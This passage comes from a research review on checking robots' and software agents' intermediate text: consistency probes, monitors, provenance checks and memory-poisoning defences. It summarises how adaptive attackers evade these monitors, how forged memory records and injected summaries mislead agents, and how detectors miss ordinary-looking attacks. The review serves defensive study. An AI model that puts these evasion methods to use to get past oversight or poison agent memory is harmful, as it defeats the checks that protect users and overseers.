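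These results come from simple tasks, such as picking up one object or putting it on a plate, where the subtask nearly repeats the instruction. That is the easiest case for a similarity score. A longer task with subtasks like the rain jacket example would probably cause more false alarms.

Huang and colleagues also tested the detectors on patterns designed to mislead the robot, not the detectors. They report no test against an *adaptive attacker*, one who knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it. The rejection rates therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know that the check exists.

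### How false alarms add up

Accepting 86% of clean cases may sound good, but a robot writes many texts in the course of one task. If each clean text passes with probability p, and the checks are independent of one another, the chance that n texts in a row all pass is

P(no false alarm) = pⁿ

With p = 0.86 and ten texts, this is 22%, so the robot would raise at least one false alarm in 78% of its clean runs. DeepThinkVLA writes a new chain every ten steps and had up to 300 steps per attempt, so it could need as many as 30 checks. With the same p, only about 1% of clean 300-step attempts would finish without an alarm. For 90% of them to finish without one, the check would have to accept about 99.65% of clean texts.

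This calculation applies only if the 86% is a rate per step. Huang and colleagues do not say whether their rates are per step or per episode, but each check examines one text, which suggests they are per step. If they are per episode, 86% of clean episodes pass, however many checks each contains.

Even if the rates count steps, 22% is probably too low, because the checks are not independent. Images taken moments apart look much alike, so a detector that finds the carrot once will probably find it again. If all ten checks in a run passed or failed together, 86% of runs would finish without an alarm. The real figure would lie between 22% and 86%.

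Stopping the robot only after two failed checks in a row would reduce false alarms. With ten independent checks, 85% of clean runs would finish instead of 22%. False alarms probably come in clusters, though, which would make the gain smaller. The robot would also act on one more bad text before it stopped. That may be acceptable when the attack is a printed pattern, because the pattern has to keep working until the arm holds the knife.

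### An attacker who knows the check

In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh and colleagues tested a check on DeepThinkVLA against an adaptive attacker. They call it a plan-action consistency probe, but it mainly compares the reasoning text with the instruction. Its score is a weighted sum:

s = 0.5 × objects + 0.2 × direction + 0.15 × gripper + 0.15 × form

The first term measures whether the text and the instruction name the same object. The other terms cover the direction of movement, whether the gripper should open or close, and whether the text is a well-formed sentence. A low total is suspicious.

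The *AUC* measures the probe's performance as the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attacked case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What changed | AUC |
|---|---|
| Object names in the text, by an attacker who ignores the probe | 0.996 |
| Object names in the text, by an attacker who evades the object score | 0.493 |
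| Object names in the text, by an attacker who evades the object and direction scores | 0.259 |
| The camera image, by noise calculated to mislead the model | 0.55–0.69 |
| The camera image, by random noise | 0.46–0.63 |

The probe usually rated the attacked text as more trustworthy than the clean text, so its AUC of 0.259 is worse than guessing.

The adaptive attack evaded the probe without becoming weaker. In robot runs with the probe switched on, the simple swap and the adaptive attack each lowered task success by about 8 percentage points. The probe flagged 98.9% of the simple swaps but only 5.5% of the adaptive ones, slightly less than the 6.3% of clean cases it wrongly flagged (its *false-positive rate*).

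The probe was easy to evade because it relied on one of its four scores. On simple swaps, the object score alone had an AUC of 1.000, while the other three did no better than chance. Trinh and colleagues treat the result as a limit on checks that match object names, not as proof that every consistency check fails. A model that judged the meaning of the whole text, as GPT-5 did for InstructVLA, might be harder to evade, but neither group tested such a model against an adaptive attacker.

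The attacker in this experiment could also edit the reasoning text directly. An attacker who can only place a pattern on the table has much less control over the wording and might find the same probe harder to evade.

### Why altered images are hard to catch

The probe did poorly on altered images, although nobody had adapted those attacks to it. Trinh and colleagues attribute this to the structure of DeepThinkVLA, which converts the camera image into an internal representation and uses that to produce both the text and the movement, so an altered image affects both.

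Suppose the noise makes a bowl seem further left than it is. The model may then write that the bowl is on the left and move the arm left. The text and the movement are both wrong, but they agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

This is a good reason to doubt action-with-text checks, but it doesn't fully explain the probe's low scores, because the probe mostly compared the text with the instruction. A simpler explanation is that the noise seldom changed which object the text named. The researchers calculated the noise to change the robot's movements, but the text kept most of its meaning. The probe's average score on clean runs was 0.867, and no level of noise changed it by more than 0.022.

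That would also explain why Huang and colleagues' detectors caught about nine in ten image attacks when this probe caught so few. The printed patterns make the robot write about the attacker's object, which contradicts the instruction. Noise that disturbs the robot's movement without changing the object it names doesn't create this contradiction. A high detection rate on one kind of image attack is therefore weak evidence of a high rate on the other.

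Comparing the text with the image might catch a misplaced bowl if the checker sees the bowl correctly. But a checker that uses the robot's own vision model could repeat the robot's mistake and report that the text is correct. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, show that a single altered image can make a vision-language model misidentify an object when it writes a caption, detects objects and locates them.

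Using a different vision model for the check gives some protection. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that different image encoders attend to different parts of the same picture, so a change designed for one may not affect another. But an attacker can try to mislead several encoders at once, as researchers did when they altered product photographs for web agents. A different model also doesn't protect against a misleading paper sign, because any model that can read will read it the same way.

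### Checkers that know less

Some robot systems give the verifier its own view of the task so that it does not rely only on the robot's account. In *MotorMind* (2026), the verifier receives images from before and after each step, along with the robot's report of what it did. Its instructions state that it is not the robot and need not agree with it.

The verifier still takes the claim as input, though. Other vision-language models often gave more weight to a plain written statement than to an image that contradicted it, so a false claim might also skew the verifier's output.

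In *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (2026), a separate model checks each movement using only the images from before, during and after it. The model does not receive the user's command, the task history or the planner's reasoning. It describes what has visibly changed and judges whether the robot can go on to the next step. If the gripper missed or the object has not moved, the planner can make a new plan.

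False text cannot influence a monitor that never receives it, but this monitor also has no information about what the user wanted. If the arm lifts a knife instead of a carrot, the monitor can report that the knife has moved, but the planner has to identify this as a mistake. If the planner's own text includes "pick up the knife", the planner would treat the report as confirmation.

Both checks also happen after the robot has moved. It can still repeat a failed grasp, but the checks may come too late if the arm has already handed someone a knife.

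### When is stopping the safe outcome?

A check has to lead to some response, and the simplest is to stop. Trinh and colleagues measured the effect of stopping by adding a second signal to their probe, which scores how unusual each movement is compared with clean runs of the same task. The combined score is

s = α(1 − φ) + (1 − α)ψ

where φ is the probe's score for the text and ψ is the score for unusual movement, both from 0 to 1. The weight α sets how much the text counts. At α = 1 the monitor uses only the text, and at α = 0 only the movement.

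The researchers set the alarm threshold to flag about 8% of clean episodes. Because they counted whole episodes, false alarms do not add up with each step, whereas they might with Huang and colleagues' detectors. They then applied the monitor to recorded runs in which strong calculated noise had cut DeepThinkVLA's success rate to 49.8%. No setting raised the success rate.

Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor could not have raised the success rate. Every flagged run counted as a failure, so the monitor could only lower the rate or leave it unchanged.

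The researchers used recorded runs and knew how each one had ended without the monitor, so their figures allow a more useful comparison. Subtracting the successful runs the monitor would have stopped from all the runs it flagged gives the number of failing runs it would have stopped.

| Weight on the text (α) | Clean runs flagged | Attacked runs flagged | Flagged runs that would have succeeded | Flagged runs that would have failed | Share of all failures flagged |
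|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (movement only) | 3.5% | 19.8% | 7.7% | 12.1% | 24% |
| 0.25 | 9.5% | 40.8% | 13.2% | 27.6% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 8.5% | 27.7% | 7.7% | 20.0% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 9.0% | 23.7% | 7.0% | 16.7% | 33% |
| 1 (text only) | 3.7% | 4.2% | 1.0% | 3.2% | 6% |

The text-only monitor has the highest success rate, 48.8%, because it hardly ever raises an alarm, and it flags only 6% of the failing runs. The monitor with a weight of 0.25 has the lowest success rate, 36.7%, but it flags more than half of the failing runs. Which monitor is better depends on how much damage a failing run does.

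The recordings are not enough to determine that, because a failure here means only that the robot did not finish its task. It might have knocked something over or simply missed the bowl. The table also does not show whether the alarm came before or after the mistake.

The comparison depends heavily on where the threshold is set. In another analysis, the combined monitor appeared to beat the text-only monitor by 24.6 percentage points, but the text-only monitor used a threshold that stopped 40–67% of clean episodes. The advantage disappeared once the researchers set both monitors to the same false-positive rate.

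An adaptive attacker could also evade the movement signal. With text and movement weighted equally, the combined monitor's AUC fell from about 0.90 to 0.67 on one LIBERO suite and 0.79 on another. That attacker evaded only the movement score, so one who also evaded the text score might lower the AUC further.

Whether an alarm is worth acting on depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose one run in 1,000 is attacked, and a check stops 92% of attacked runs and 14% of clean ones. These are roughly the rates for InstructVLA, if its rates refer to whole episodes. Over 100,000 runs, the check would stop 92 attacks and interrupt 13,986 clean runs, or about 152 needless stops for each attack stopped. Stopping at every alarm is worthwhile only if an attack does more than about 152 times as much harm as a needless stop. That could easily be true of a robot that hands knives to people, but not of one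 that sorts fruit.

Stopping also has to be safe. An arm above a table can usually freeze where it is, but a car in a motorway lane, a drone in the air or an arm pouring boiling water can't just freeze. These machines need a safe way to finish, such as pulling over, landing or putting the kettle down. An attacker who only wants to put a robot out of action could do so by setting off its alarm repeatedly.

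A gentler response to an alarm is to ask the user. If an arm is asked for a carrot and outputs a box around a knife, a short question would take a few seconds. But if the robot asked in 78% of its clean runs, people would soon learn to say yes without looking.

### Matching the movement to the plan

Even a careful reading of a robot's text does not verify its movement. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the action can change while the explanation stays the same.

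*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method that compares what the robot writes with the movement it computes, before the robot moves. SEAL was designed for ordinary mistakes, not attacks. In one example, the user wants the alphabet soup and the butter in a basket. The robot correctly writes that it should pick up the soup, but the movement it computes would grasp the cream cheese.

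SEAL makes the robot produce several possible movements for the same written step, ten in most of the experiments. A simulator predicts how each would end. GPT-4o then receives an image from the start of the task, the predicted final image and the written step, and judges whether the movement would complete the step. The robot carries out the first movement that passes.

On tasks like those in its training data, the robot succeeded 94–97% of the time with SEAL, and the researchers reported an 8% gain from checking. On new combinations of familiar tasks, SEAL beat earlier methods by up to 15%. It helped most when the researchers changed the background and the camera's viewpoint. The robot then succeeded 45% of the time, and SEAL beat the next best method by more than 17%.

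With ten candidates, choosing a movement took 347 milliseconds, most of it spent waiting for GPT-4o. The verifier sometimes misjudged fine contact between the gripper and an object, or scenes where one object hid another. SEAL also cannot help if none of the candidates is good.

All of this took place in simulation, where SEAL could predict each outcome by running a copy of the same simulator. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them, and errors in either could make a bad movement look good.

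SEAL assumes that the written plan is right, which is reasonable for its intended use. On familiar tasks, the robot's text was correct every time in one set of tests, and most failures came from the movements. But the verifier compares the outcome with the plan and does not receive the user's instruction. If an attacker changed the plan from picking up the soup to picking up the cream cheese, SEAL would reject movements that picked up the soup and choose ones that picked up the cream cheese.

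It would probably carry out the false plan more reliably than the same robot without it. Suppose the robot follows a false plan in only 30% of its attempts, because the instruction still pulls it towards the soup. If SEAL draws ten independent candidates, the chance that at least one follows the false plan is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

A perfect verifier would find that candidate, and the robot would carry it out. The 30% is hypothetical, and Wu and colleagues did not test corrupted plans. But the calculation shows how making a robot follow its text more faithfully can remove the protection it had from sometimes ignoring that text. An obvious fix would be to give the verifier the user's instruction as well as the plan, so that it could reject the plan itself.

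### Checking each link

Pinocchio, the critic that Foutter and colleagues trained for driving models, checks five pairs separately for consistency, including text and movement. The table shows its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent cases.

| Pair | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Camera image and scene description | 81% |
| Scene description and reason for the manoeuvre | 78% |
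| Reason and driving command | 94% |
| Driving command and planned path | 88% |
| Reason and planned path | 90% |

Comparing the last pair, the stated reason and the path, would expose a failure that the other comparisons can miss. A car might write that it is slowing for a cyclist, then write a command that does not mention braking, and follow that command exactly without slowing down.

Pinocchio does worst on the two pairs that involve the scene description, where a corrupted image would first show up. An error rate of around 20% would be far too high for an alarm that runs many times on every journey. None of the five pairs includes the navigation instruction, so a text that fits the road but takes the passenger to the wrong place could pass all five checks.

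The critic is a small vision-language model trained on labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four people judged 100 examples, and Gemini's labels matched the majority judgment in 87–95% of the cases where the two could be compared. The training examples included ordinary mistakes and contradictions that the researchers inserted into the text, but no images altered to mislead a model. The accuracy figures therefore do not show how well Pinocchio would detect an attack.

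Foutter and colleagues use Pinocchio as a teacher, not as an alarm. During training, the driving model earns a reward that is roughly

reward = −(path error) + log c₁ + log c₂ + … + log c₅

where each c is the probability that Pinocchio assigns to one pair being consistent. The logarithm falls steeply as c approaches zero, so one glaring contradiction costs the model a lot even if the other four pairs are fine. False alarms matter less in this role, because a wrong judgement slightly distorts the training and does not stop a car.

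The model was trained on American roads. On German roads, all five pairs were consistent in 61.4% of its outputs, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths, but its path error was about 4% larger. A third model, rewarded for reasoning like that of expert demonstrations, reached 57.5% consistency and described the scene correctly in 76.9% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the first model. Foutter and colleagues suggest that the first model picked up Pinocchio's weakness in judging scenes.

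Gemini supplied the labels used to train Pinocchio and scored the final results, so some of the improvement may reflect Gemini's tendencies more than better reasoning. Gemini also scored the test with fires, falling cyclists and oncoming cars. In that test, the Pinocchio-trained model's text and path both responded correctly to the hazard, and for matching reasons, in 7.6% of 66 scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, a difference of about two scenes.

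## Can a software agent's plans, summaries and memories be checked against their sources?

Checking a robot's text often means interpreting a camera image, which the checker can misread just as the robot did. A software agent works mostly from text, which is easier to compare. When compaction removes old messages from the model's context, the harness often still has the originals. If a summary records that the user approved a setup script, the harness can search everything the user typed for that approval.

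Dabirsiaghi, who compared the nine coding harnesses, built and tested a check of this kind. It runs as ordinary code after the model writes its summary, so it does not rely on the model following a warning. If it finds nothing in the user's messages to support a claim, it keeps the claim but stops attributing it to the user.

### Matching a claim to its author

The simplest version of this check accepts a claim only if the same words appear in one of the user's messages. This caught nearly every false approval, but it also demoted 72–100% of the legitimate content, because good summaries reword and combine what people write. For example, if a user types "get the tests passing, but leave the Makefile alone" and the summary records "Do not modify the Makefile," the check demotes the claim even though it is correct, because the message doesn't contain that sentence.

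Dabirsiaghi's better version, the *provenance contrast* check, also compares each claim with the untrusted material the agent has read, such as web pages and files. In outline, it computes

contrast = (similarity to untrusted text) − (similarity to the user's messages)

and demotes the claim if the contrast is above a threshold. The reworded line about the Makefile is still closer to the user's message than to any web page, so it keeps its attribution. An approval that came from a setup guide is closer to the guide.

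| Threshold | Legitimate claims demoted | False claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 1% | 70% |
| 0.15 | 2% | 77% |
| 0.10 | 6% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 9% | 82% |

Dabirsiaghi recommends a threshold of 0.15. Lowering it to 0.05 catches only 5 percentage points more of the false claims and demotes 7 points more of the legitimate ones. Even if only 2% of legitimate claims were wrongly demoted, about a third of clean summaries would have at least one such error, assuming that each summary contained 20 claims about the user's wishes and the errors were independent (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%).

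The harm from wrongly demoting a claim depends on the claim. An agent can ask again for a genuine permission it has lost, but losing a genuine restriction might lead it to edit a file the user told it to leave alone.

The 324 legitimate claims in this test came from only four sessions, which may not cover the hardest cases, such as short replies. If the agent asks whether to run the script from the guide and the user answers "yes", a correct summary will resemble the guide far more than the word "yes". The check might then demote a real approval.

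Nobody had adapted the attacks to this check, so it would probably catch at most 77% of attacks by someone who knew about it. Dabirsiaghi expects that a false statement written in the user's style would often get through. Such a statement would be close to both the web page and the user's messages, so the check would have little difference to measure. An outsider usually cannot read those messages, but could guess what people tend to ask for when they open a particular setup guide.

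### Warning the summariser or protecting the labels

A simpler defence is to tell the summarising model to ignore instructions it finds in the history, as a rule in Gemini CLI's summary prompt does. Gemini CLI also keeps message roles in a separate field, which protects it with or without the rule. Dabirsiaghi tested the rule alone by combining Gemini CLI's prompt with a history that marked roles with text labels, as pi does. The table shows how often the summary recorded a false statement as the user's.

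| Company behind the model | No rule | Gemini CLI's rule | Dabirsiaghi's own rule about attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 53% | 46% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 83% | 62% | 74% |
| Zhipu | 86% | 60% | 69% |

Gemini CLI's rule lowered the rate by 7 to 26 points, but the 7-point drop could be due to chance. Neither rule was best for all three companies' models.

These averages again combine trials with an imitated user label and trials with plain text. For the Anthropic and OpenAI models together, the rule reduced the rate from 79% to 69% with the label and from 28% to 3% without it. A warning therefore seems to work well against text that makes a claim, but it works poorly against text that appears to come from the user, probably because the summariser's job is to record what the user wants.

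This is a good argument for altering imitated role labels, the repair suggested earlier. With pi's prompt, altering them would probably lower the rate from 87% to the 6% measured for plain text. The contrast check would lower it only to about 20%, because it misses 23% of the false claims. But Dabirsiaghi did not test a repaired harness. The evidence for typed roles is more direct, because it comes from harnesses that already use them.

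### Recording the source instead of inferring it

The contrast check uses a message's wording to infer who wrote it, which is information the harness has already discarded. The attacker chooses the wording, so the mathematical limit that Fei and colleagues proved applies here. If the harness keeps a separate record of who wrote each message, text from a web page is still recorded as "web page" even if it imitates the user perfectly.

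Typed roles record where each message came from, but the summariser loses this record when it merges many messages into one text. Each statement then needs its own source. Dabirsiaghi recommends storing every statement with its source and keeping the two together through later compactions. The summary should also have its own role, so that it does not return to the conversation as a user message. Otherwise a later check could treat an old summary as something the user typed and count it as support for a false claim.

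A summarising model that fills in the source of a statement could get it wrong. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the model may include readable hints about where a statement came from, but the software uses metadata that the platform records to decide what the agent may do. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) also ties the authority to act to an origin recorded by a trusted monitor. The reason is that once an agent has rewritten a web page in its own words, the note reads like any other it has made.

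A record of the source is useful only if an attacker cannot edit it. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who can write to an agent's memory. The attacker forges entries that name the agent as their source and are marked as verified, so a simple source check accepts them. *MemLineage* (2026) addresses this by cryptographically binding a trust label to each entry. It also records which earlier entries the agent used to write a new one, so a note based on a summary of a web page remains linked to the page.

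Strict rules about sources can make an agent less useful. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* criticises *MemLineage* for never letting untrusted information lead to an action, even when the information is legitimate. For example, a supplier's invoice is untrusted text, and an assistant that can never act on the account number in it cannot pay the supplier.

### Screening what enters long-term memory

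By the time an agent uses a note from long-term memory, the original page or conversation may be gone, so many defences examine text before the agent stores it. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors on their memory attacks. The last two columns of the table separate attacks with a recognisable pattern, such as a command or a repeated claim, from attacks that look like ordinary information.

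| Defence | Attacks detected | Clean inputs flagged | Detected, recognisable pattern | Detected, ordinary-looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |

DataFilter flagged clean inputs more than twice as often as attacks. PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model as its detector, did best but still missed more than half of the ordinary-looking attacks. Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection rate for them from 18.3% to 46.7%, but also raised its false-positive rate from 0.3% to 5.3%. Adapting PromptArmor to memory attacks made it slightly worse overall.

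Checking notes already in memory has similar limits. In *MemMorph* (2026), false records of past experience steer an agent towards the attacker's choice of tool. A separate model that looked for suspicious entries lowered the attack's success rate by 23.7 percentage points, but the attack still succeeded on more than half the tasks.

Pulipaka and colleagues tried warning the assistant not to form memories from outside content. A simple warning barely helped some models, and GPT-5.4 still recorded 96.8% of the false facts meant to change its conversation. A warning refined by an automatic method called GEPA worked much better, at least until the attacker adapted to it. The next table shows how often each model recorded those false facts.

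| Model | No defence | GEPA warning | GEPA warning, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% | 25.2% |

(The paper's text gives 21.8% instead of 25.2% for DeepSeek.) The warning still let the models save things that users directly asked them to remember. But a company that tested it only against the original attack would have thought Kimi K2.6 nearly safe. Putting markers around outside content and adding a simple warning worked better on Kimi, at 3.0% against the adaptive attacker, but left DeepSeek at 56.4%.

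Pulipaka and colleagues also found that successful attacks leave traces in the model's internal activity. Small classifiers trained on this activity from as few as 125 documents separated attacked documents from clean ones with an AUC above 0.95. A classifier trained on one model performed close to chance on another unless the researchers first aligned the two models' internal representations.

Yang and colleagues tested no defences in *MemoryDojo*, but their results suggest that a memory system's design can partly protect an agent. Graphiti, which retrieved the malicious instruction least often in the main test, also completed the most ordinary tasks, at 80.5%. However, when the researchers filled the memory with ordinary conversations first, agents using Graphiti answered 70.2% of questions about those conversations correctly, against 76.9% with A-MEM. The two systems differ in many ways,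 so whatever made Graphiti retrieve fewer malicious notes did not necessarily lower its score.

### Comparing memories with one another

Some false notes in an agent's memory look reasonable and become dangerous only when combined with a particular request. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a note advising an agent to prioritise urgent-looking emails, which becomes harmful when the urgent email is a phishing attempt. The system checks each note against other memories relevant to the same request.

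It first retrieves several related memories. For each one, the agent's model explains how that memory would lead it to handle the request, and the system reduces the explanation to a short chain of entities and relations, called a path. It then excludes memory i if

divergence(pathᵢ, all paths) > τ

where τ is a set threshold. If one memory leads the agent to trust the phishing email and the others do not, the system leaves that memory out. It also stores the rejected path as a "lesson". Before the agent acts, the system looks for lessons that resemble its new plan and makes the agent reconsider if it finds any.

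Wei and colleagues report that this cut attack success rates by more than 95%. The reduction was over 97% in tests on an agent that works with medical records, but they report only "more than 60%" for indirect attacks, which trick the agent into storing the attacker's examples itself.

A-MemGuard checks memories against each other rather than against their sources, and it assumes that most of them are genuine. Karamchandani and colleagues broke that assumption by adding forged records that cited earlier forgeries, until most of the records supported the false account. An attacker might not have to write all the supporting records, because agents in *MemoryDojo* that carried out a malicious instruction often stored a record of doing so, which could then count as further support for it.

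The method also needs other records to compare against. *MemForm* (2026) tests an adapted version of A-MemGuard that has to skip the comparison when it has only one record, so the first false note on a new subject would pass unchecked. The comparison could also wrongly flag a true note. When a user moves house, for example, the first memory of the new address disagrees with all the older ones.

Generating a separate explanation for every memory also takes time. *MIND* (2026) reports that its lightweight filter is 70.4% faster than A-MemGuard. The filter lowered one measure of attack success from 72.8% to 33.9% on one question-answering test.

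Karamchandani and colleagues propose a different defence that scores each record for structural signs of forgery. It reduced their attack's success rate to as low as 0% and raised no false alarms on 326 clean records. They leave testing against an attacker with full knowledge of the system to future work, so this result has the same weakness as the contrast check's 77% result.

### Protecting a stored plan

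An agent can check a plan against the user's request, but a good plan contains steps the user never mentioned. This is why Agent-E's planner, which compares new steps with the request, still accepted many of the chained injections.

Patlan and colleagues suggest training models to notice inconsistencies in their context, and storing that context with strict isolation and integrity guarantees. They tested neither idea. A harness could, for instance, keep the plan where no other program can write, or store a cryptographic fingerprint that stops matching if another program edits the file. Either method should stop an attacker who has access only to a shared folder, but wouldn't help if a malicious comment persuaded the agent to change its own plan, because the edit would come from an authorised writer.

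Another option is to rebuild the plan from the user's request alone. A model that receives no web content and no stored plan has no attacker's text to copy. Patlan and colleagues did not test this either. The new plan would lack everything useful the agent had learned from the web, and two unaltered plans for the same request can differ a good deal, so a mismatch with the stored plan would be weak evidence of an attack.

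Using the original request to limit what the agent can do may work better. In the simulated bank described earlier, Progent never permitted a payment to the attacker when it used the user's words instead of the summary. Merely repeating the request to the agent gave little protection in *AgentLAB*. The difference may be that Progent enforces its list in software, whereas a reminder leaves the decision to the model that the attacker is trying to influence.

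### When the source itself is false

Checking a summary against its source doesn't establish that the source can be trusted. In that bank test, a summary could accurately report the account number given in the landlord's notice, and the metadata could correctly name the notice as the source, even though the number belongs to the attacker.

*Utility Under Attack* (2026) added false statements of this kind to a standard memory benchmark. A screening step that examined the content of each memory rejected none of the 360 false ones. The paper also tested a ranking formula that gave memories from trusted sources a bonus, and concluded that the bonus had no usable setting. Untrusted memories, true or false, could not compete with even moderately similar trusted ones.

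Provenance can still help an agent decide when to look for more evidence. If an account number appears only in the notice, the agent could ask the user before sending money there. The user may not know the right number, though, and might have to phone the landlord.

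## Would agents be safer without intermediate text?

Checks on intermediate text miss many attacks, so a designer might prefer to have no text to check. A robot that goes straight from image and instruction to movement computes

a ~ P(a | O, I)

This formula has no r, so an attacker with write access has no intermediate text to edit. The attacker can still alter the camera image, the instruction or the model. Whether the robot is safer overall therefore depends partly on whether generating intermediate text makes those other attacks easier or harder.

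### Three robots under the same attacks

Trinh and colleagues compared three VLAs on the four LIBERO suites in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*. OpenVLA-OFT does not reason before it moves, while DeepThinkVLA first writes its usual paragraph of reasoning. RD-VLA reasons in *hidden states*, the lists of numbers a model passes between its layers. It runs the same block of layers twelve times to refine those numbers, then converts the result into a movement.

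The table shows how often each robot completed its task, in 600 attempts per figure.

| Camera images | OpenVLA-OFT (no reasoning) | DeepThinkVLA (text) | RD-VLA (hidden states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.5% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
| Random noise | 89.0% | 92.7% | 14.8% |
| Misleading noise, calculated in one step | 83.5% | 55.8% | 65.2% |
| Misleading noise, refined over ten steps | 18.2% | 49.8% | 0.0% |

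RD-VLA did far worse than the others under random noise and the ten-step attack. Its 65.2% under the one-step attack is not comparable, because the researchers calculated that attack's noise for DeepThinkVLA.

Of the other two robots, DeepThinkVLA did much better under the ten-step attack and OpenVLA-OFT did much better under the one-step attack. Their difference under random noise could be due to chance. Their ranking also varied under ordinary changes to the tasks. With a different camera viewpoint, DeepThinkVLA succeeded 76.2% of the time, OpenVLA-OFT 57.5% and RD-VLA 13.8%. With reworded instructions, the figures were 72.5%, 85.0% and 25.4%, respectively.

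These results cannot show which design is safer, because the models differ in more than how they reason. OpenVLA-OFT has about 7 billion parameters, DeepThinkVLA about 3 billion and RD-VLA 0.5 billion. They also differ in their training and in how they produce movements, and DeepThinkVLA is built on a different family of vision-language models from the other two.

Trinh and colleagues argue that size does not explain the results, since the middle-sized robot held up best under random noise. This rules out size as the whole explanation, but RD-VLA could still be fragile partly because it is small. A fairer test would train the same base model in all three ways, then repeat the comparison with other base models. Trinh and colleagues tried to add a second robot that reasons in text, but could not get it to complete any LIBERO tasks. They accept that their findings describe only the three models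 they tested and may not apply to other models of the same kinds.

### Switching the reasoning off

One of their tests avoids this problem by comparing DeepThinkVLA with and without text in its reasoning chain, keeping everything else the same. Under random noise, success fell from 92.7% to 91.2% when the chain was left empty, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.35). With unaltered images, it fell from 93.0% to 92.7%. A further analysis indicated that any effect of the text was smaller than five percentage points in either direction.

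DeepThinkVLA's resistance to random noise therefore seems to come mostly from something other than its text. The researchers had not trained the model to work with an empty chain, so emptying the chain could have lowered its performance and made the text look more useful than it was. But they ran this test only with unaltered images and random noise, so it does not show whether the text helped under the ten-step attack, where DeepThinkVLA had its largest lead over OpenVLA-OFT.

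For these tasks, dropping the text seems worthwhile. Removing it lowered performance by 0.3 points on unaltered images, whereas swapping object names in the text lowered it by about 8 points in the same study. However, the instruction was correct throughout, so the robot had little need for the text.

### Why fewer steps did not help

RD-VLA's fragility has an intuitive explanation. If each pass through the repeated block multiplies an error by L, then K passes multiply it by

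L^K

Trinh and colleagues estimated L, the factor by which each pass magnifies an error, at about 1.19 from the robot's response to random noise. Twelve passes should then magnify an error about twice as much as eight (1.192⁴ ≈ 2.0), so running fewer passes should make the robot safer.

They tested this by running RD-VLA with four, eight and twelve passes under the ten-step attack. For each number of passes, they divided the change in the robot's movement by the size of the change in the image.

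| Passes | Success, unaltered images | Success, ten-step attack | Movement change per unit of image change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 48.7 |
| 8 | 88.0% | 0.0% | 48.7 |
| 12 | 89.2% | 0.0% | 49.0 |

The last column barely changes, so errors did not build up with each pass, contrary to the prediction. The researchers think this is because the block settles on an answer quickly and later passes hardly alter it. If the altered image leads to a wrong answer early, stopping sooner does not help. They locate the weakness in the part that processes the image and in the answer the block settles on.

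The figures may also be flat because the movements were already about as wrong as they could get, so extra passes could not have made them measurably worse. In a separate comparison, halving the strength of the attack changed the average movement error by less than 2%, which is consistent with this. Repeating the depth test with milder noise would help separate the two explanations.

A supervisor also cannot read hidden reasoning, because it contains no words. An attacker who controlled the server could presumably change the underlying numbers instead of text, and the change would be harder to notice than a false object name.

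### Reasoning in training but not in use

A robot might keep much of the benefit of reasoning without writing any text while it works. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for doing this, called ECoT-Lite, and considers three reasons why reasoning might help a robot. Learning to write the reasoning might help the model learn useful features of a scene, reading it during training might make movements easier to learn, or the extra tokens might give the model more computation.

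Adding meaningless tokens lowered average success in simulation from 67.4% to about 64%, which is evidence against the third explanation. Showing reasoning to the model during training, without teaching it to write any, raised success only to 70.3%. The two methods in the last rows of this table did better.

| Method | LIBERO-90 (simulation) | Real robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning at any stage | 67.4% | 50.5% |
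| Writes reasoning before it acts | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Trains with reasoning in only some examples, writes none in use | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Learns to write reasoning first, then learns movements; writes none in use | 72.8% | 69.4% |

In simulation, the third method kept almost all the benefit of reasoning. On the real arm, the best text-free method kept about 19 of the 27 points that reasoning added. The 8-point gap could be due to chance, since the real-world tests included 444 trials across all four methods. The other method's 17-point gap is probably too large to be due to chance.

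Chen and colleagues suggest that LIBERO-90 is narrow enough for a model to learn what its reasoning would contain. It has 90 tasks, while the real-robot training data cover thousands. Without text, the real arm more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. When asked to reach for ketchup, a wrench or a mallet, it succeeded in 66.7% of trials with text, but in 22.2% and 0% with the two text-free methods. The text-free methods did better at placing an object to the left or right of another, succeeding in 100% of trials, compared with 75% with text. Each of these figures comes from only a few trials.

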